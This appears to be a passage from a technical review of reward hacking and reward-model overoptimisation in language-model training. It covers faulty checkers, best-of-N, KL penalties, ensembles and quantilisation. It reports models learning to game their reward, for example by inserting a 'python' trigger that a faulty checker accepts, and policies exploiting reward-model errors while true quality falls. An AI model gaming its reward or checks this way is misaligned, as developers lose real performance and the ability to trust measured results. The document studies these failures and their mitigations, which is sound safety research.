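When a phrase tends to appear in good answers, it spreads with them, and learning then stalls. A phrase that tends to appear in bad answers disappears if it is rare enough at the start, but can ruin the model if it is common. The last two phrases have nearly the same average advantage, but the run with one ended near the clean result and the run with the other ended near zero.

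The initial error rate was also a poor predictor of final performance in another comparison. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse final policy. Errors that recurred only some of the time were less harmful. When the "python" rule worked in 80% of cases, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they did not exploit it. An unreliable trigger earns less reward on average than a correct answer, while one that always works earns the same.

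A reward model that gives higher scores to confident or long answers resembles the checker that accepts "Certainly", since the rewarded feature is common and often accompanies good answers. The comparison is loose because a reward model gives graded scores, so a policy may earn more reward from such a feature than from being right. These checkers never gave more than the reward for a correct answer. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted any answer in a certain range of lengths. This mostly just slowed training, because the models had trouble producing answers in that range.

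Using a perfect checker, which gives the true reward, on every tenth step was enough to get the models past most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the faulty checker then accepted every response, it provided no learning signal, and the models learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

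Plesner and colleagues replaced the code tests with language-model judges that predicted the test results, which introduced errors that nobody had designed. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 86.9%, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

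## Theory and experiments: optimising a policy against a faulty reward model

Corrections for label noise make a reward model's scores more accurate on outputs like those in its training data. But a policy trained on these scores soon produces different outputs, which the reward model also has to score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model's error depends on the policy, because optimisation changes which outputs the model has to extrapolate to.

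### How selection makes rare errors common

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are poor but get the highest scores, and the reward model ranks the other 99% correctly. Its accuracy on random test pairs is at least 98%, because only about 2% of pairs contain an overrated answer. But best-of-N selection picks an overrated answer whenever the N answers include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

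| N | Share of selected answers that are overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

If the reward model had underrated 1% of the answers instead, best-of-100 would have lost almost nothing, because plenty of good answers would remain.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. If all answers would otherwise score the same, overrating 1% of them by 5 points makes them 60% of the policy's output under a KL penalty with β = 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact expression for the true reward lost in this way, in which each error appears as e^(error/β). A reward can fail even if it rises with quality on ordinary outputs. In a three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the worst output starts with a probability of only 2% but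 has the highest score, so strong optimisation moves the policy towards it.

### What a low average error guarantees

Let e be the average error of the scores on the training distribution, and let D(y) be output y's share of that distribution. The error on y is at most e/D(y), since a larger error would by itself push the average above e. If every output has a share of at least D_min, the policy that maximises the score loses at most 2e/D_min.

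A small enough e therefore guarantees a good policy for a given training distribution, but no single value of e is small enough for every distribution. If e is 0.001 and a worthless output makes up 0.1% of the data, the reward model can overrate that output by a full point and score everything else perfectly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues, proves both results for Markov decision processes and finds that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a reference policy. For a language model, most possible answers have a probability so close to zero that no achievable e would be small enough for the guarantee to apply.

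The bounds of Zhou and colleagues cover the step from labels to policy, but they assume that rewards are linear in known features. With linear rewards, an error on a rare output must also appear on common outputs that share its features, so the training data can reveal it, whereas a neural network can be wrong about the rare output alone.

For best-of-N, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the loss. If ε² is the mean squared error of the scores (this ε is unrelated to the contamination fraction), the loss can be at least of order

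min(1, ε√N).

To see why, suppose the policy produces a certain bad output with probability 1/N, and the reward model overrates it by Δ. This adds only Δ²/N to the mean squared error, so a model with root-mean-square error ε can have Δ as large as ε√N. For large N, the bad output appears among the N answers about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the model can overrate this output by 0.5, and the expected loss is about 0.32, or about six times ε.

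In problems with several steps, a policy optimised against a learned reward model can perform badly even with unlimited data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers judges who compare steps by the long-run value of where they lead. In its example, one state gives a reward of −1 per visit but leads to a state with a reward of M. The reward model that best fits the labels gives the first state a high score because of what follows it, and a policy that maximises this score stays there permanently. It earns −1 per step, while the best policy earns 0.75 if M is 10 and the example's other parameter is 0.1. This failure can occur without label noise or a shift in the outputs, but not in one-step problems, where nothing follows an answer.

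A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how fast the policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can improve much more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one, if the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to everything the initial policy produces. Random label flips shrink the gaps between scores, so they can slow training even when they don't change how responses are ranked, unless the algorithm rescales rewards as GRPO does.

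### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its comparisons and optimised policies against them. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

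- d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

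The gold judge always marked the output with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no errors. Even a perfect correction for label noise would therefore not have prevented overoptimisation. More data did reduce overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, they improved with more comparisons, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

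Gao and colleagues also explain why random error in the scores cannot account for the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward on average. This is always positive, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, but at some length this stops being true.

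DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates under DPO and similar methods follow the formula for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and can appear within the first pass through the data.

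*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall in true reward an inevitable property of a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. But the fall depends on the reward model's errors, and independent normal noise never produces one. The paper proposes HedgeTune, which looks for the point at which to stop optimising.

The best stopping point should depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for M comparisons and a KL divergence of K. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

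σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit but can still exploit errors. The logarithm also makes extra labels a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%. The theory assumes that labels on one response reveal nothing about others, though, whereas a real reward model generalises.

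Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge supported the formula. The policies' highest gold score grew roughly with √log M for proxies of three sizes. The curve had the same shape when Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of the labels contradict the gold ranking. This noise is mild for such a high error rate, because it falls mostly on pairs of similar quality and the better output is always more likely to win. A good fit also shows only that the reward grows in the same way, and the noise may still have lowered it.

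Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a setup like Gao's in which 25% of the labels were wrong. They trained five reward models and ran best-of-N on the average of their scores. The gold score eventually fell with noisy labels but not with clean ones. Label errors thus make overoptimisation worse, although it also occurs without them.

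### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score while their KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, these policies earn almost no more true reward than the reference policy.

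For example, suppose the probability that an output is overrated by more than t points is 1/t³. A policy can produce an output overrated by more than a million points once in every 100,000 outputs and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.0003 because the change affects so few outputs. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

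These policies exist, but training may not find them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also removes the problem, although this can distort a true reward that has extreme values, such as trading profits.

With light-tailed errors, a limit on the KL divergence does give a guarantee. The inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for true rewards also applies to errors. If errors on the reference policy's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a KL divergence of K can change a policy's average error by at most s√(2K). The policy with the highest score within that limit therefore loses at most

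2s√(2K)

of true reward compared with the best policy within it. If s is 0.1 and σ is 1, this is a fifth of the largest possible gain.

The assumption about the tails is difficult to check. A KL divergence of 6.2 is enough for outputs that were one in a million to become half of everything the policy produces, and a test on 10,000 outputs would probably contain none of them. Gao's best-of-N results suggest that the errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution. Because of the βd² term, the gap between proxy and gold scores eventually grows in proportion to K, while normal errors would let it grow at most in proportion to √K.

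Kwa and colleagues prove a more favourable result for when the KL divergence is penalised but not limited. As the penalty weakens, the true reward grows without bound if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and errors affect only mediocre outputs, those with true rewards between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2, so the highest scores belong almost entirely to mediocre outputs, and selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives no gain in true reward.

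Kwa and colleagues also examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores looked light-tailed on most samples, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible outputs, and Kwa and colleagues consider independence unlikely in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works.

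In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence. Coste and colleagues found that, with 25% of labels wrong, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 prevented overoptimisation of a single reward model but considerably reduced performance.

### The reward model as a corrupt reward MDP

A trained reward model fits Everitt and colleagues' definition. The states are prompts with complete answers, the observed reward is the model's score, and the corruption function is fixed because developers stop updating the reward model before they train the policy.

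During annotation, preference labels resemble decoupled feedback because annotators can judge any answer, regardless of which one the policy currently prefers, and several people can judge the same pair. If eleven annotators each err independently on 20% of pairs, their majority is wrong on 1.2%. Majority voting does not remove errors that all annotators share. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result extends to decoupled feedback if nothing limits the corruption.

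Training replaces these annotators with a single reward model that makes the same error every time it scores the same answer, so the policy cannot average out the errors by resubmitting that answer. Even though the labels came from many people, the policy is in the same position as an ordinary reinforcement learner in a corrupt reward MDP, and the theorems on zero-mean reward noise no longer apply.

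### Ensembles and pessimism

With an ensemble of reward models, several observers again score each answer. Suppose five models each overrate 1% of answers, independently of one another, and each answer receives the median of their scores. The median is too high only if at least three models overrate the same answer, which happens for about one answer in 100,000. Best-of-100 would then select an overrated answer 0.1% of the time, instead of 63% with a single model. If all five models overrate the same answers, the rate stays at 63%.

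Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching theorem for policies trained under a KL penalty. When a policy is trained on the average score of n reward models, its true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the models' expected score, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If the models' errors average to zero for every output, the expected score is the true reward, but averaging more models does not remove a bias they share. For scores between −1 and 1, the constant in the underlying bound can be as large as 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1.

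Coste and colleagues tested two more cautious ways of combining an ensemble's scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. With best-of-N, neither method led to overoptimisation, even with 25% of labels wrong, and ensembles improved final performance by up to about 75% over single models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of that required with a single model.

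These five models learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained network. They differed only in the random initialisation of the last layer and the order of the data, so they could easily share errors. The gold judge was also a neural network, so the experiment excluded many human biases. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found several kinds of reward exploitation that ensembles did not prevent. It also tried models with separate pretraining, since models with the same pretraining may share errors that come from it.

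More recent experiments agree with this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the combined judgements of several language models. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it still rose while the share of correct answers fell. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), an ensemble of reward models from different families even led to lower quality than training without any safeguard, so using models of different origins does not ensure that their errors are independent.

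The penalty for disagreement is a practical form of pessimism, but the theorems on pessimism require a set of reward functions that contains the true one. If five networks agree on a wrong score, none of them is the true reward function. Duan and colleagues propose their Bayesian reward model as an alternative that needs less computation than an ensemble, but it also estimates uncertainty from a single set of labels.

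Pessimism can still work well in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied it to best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy kept rising as the number of sampled answers grew, while under ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell.

### Fresh labels during training

Labelling the policy's latest outputs addresses the shift by adding the exploited outputs to the training data. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting training over a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k compared with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round.

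*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold judge. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best, as did restarting the policy from its original version. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often did not recover, even with a better reward model.

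These labels contained no errors either. New labels from people who share a bias would repeat it, and the policy would learn to exploit the bias instead of the reward model's own mistakes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides a guarantee for one version of this approach. The method repeatedly compares behaviour from a trusted policy with behaviour from the policy that is best under the current reward, then corrects the reward. It has the same regret bound as earlier online algorithms, up to a constant factor. But the guarantee requires that the reward is linear in known features, that the data have not ruled out either policy as optimal, and that comparing the two is almost as informative as the best available comparison.

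*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy is likely to produce, and derives an error bound for this method. Reweighting cannot help with an output that no labelled pair resembles. If the policy has made an output 100 times as likely, a single label for it may also count 100 times, so one wrong label can do a lot of damage.

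Checks can also use the true reward directly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared ways of randomly auditing the policy during training and penalising outputs that failed. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent audits with small penalties improved quality, while rare audits with large penalties barely changed it. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a perfect checker on every tenth step got models past most plateaus.

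### Limiting how likely any output can become

Quantilisation's guarantee holds whichever outputs the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates 1% of the reference policy's outputs, a policy that samples from the top-scoring tenth of those outputs will produce overrated ones at most 10% of the time.

Best-of-N similarly makes no output more than N times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is ε², its average error on the selected outputs is at most ε√N. The loss compared with best-of-N on the true reward is at most 2ε√N, which matches the lower bound above up to a constant factor. Best-of-10 is therefore about as safe as quantilising over the top tenth.

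This guarantee requires developers to know only the average error on the reference policy's outputs, which they can estimate by having careful experts score a random sample. Comparisons alone do not provide this figure, because they contain no true scores. Expert scoring also does not reveal biases that the experts share with the annotators.

A quantiliser also limits improvement, because a policy that draws from the top tenth can never produce a rare excellent answer more than ten times as often as the reference policy does. Drawing from a smaller share raises this limit but weakens the protection. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting only outputs above an ever higher score eventually yields no more true reward than the reference policy. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, the true reward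 grows without limit, provided it has no upper bound. A quantiliser's best threshold therefore depends on the same tails that determine whether a KL penalty works.
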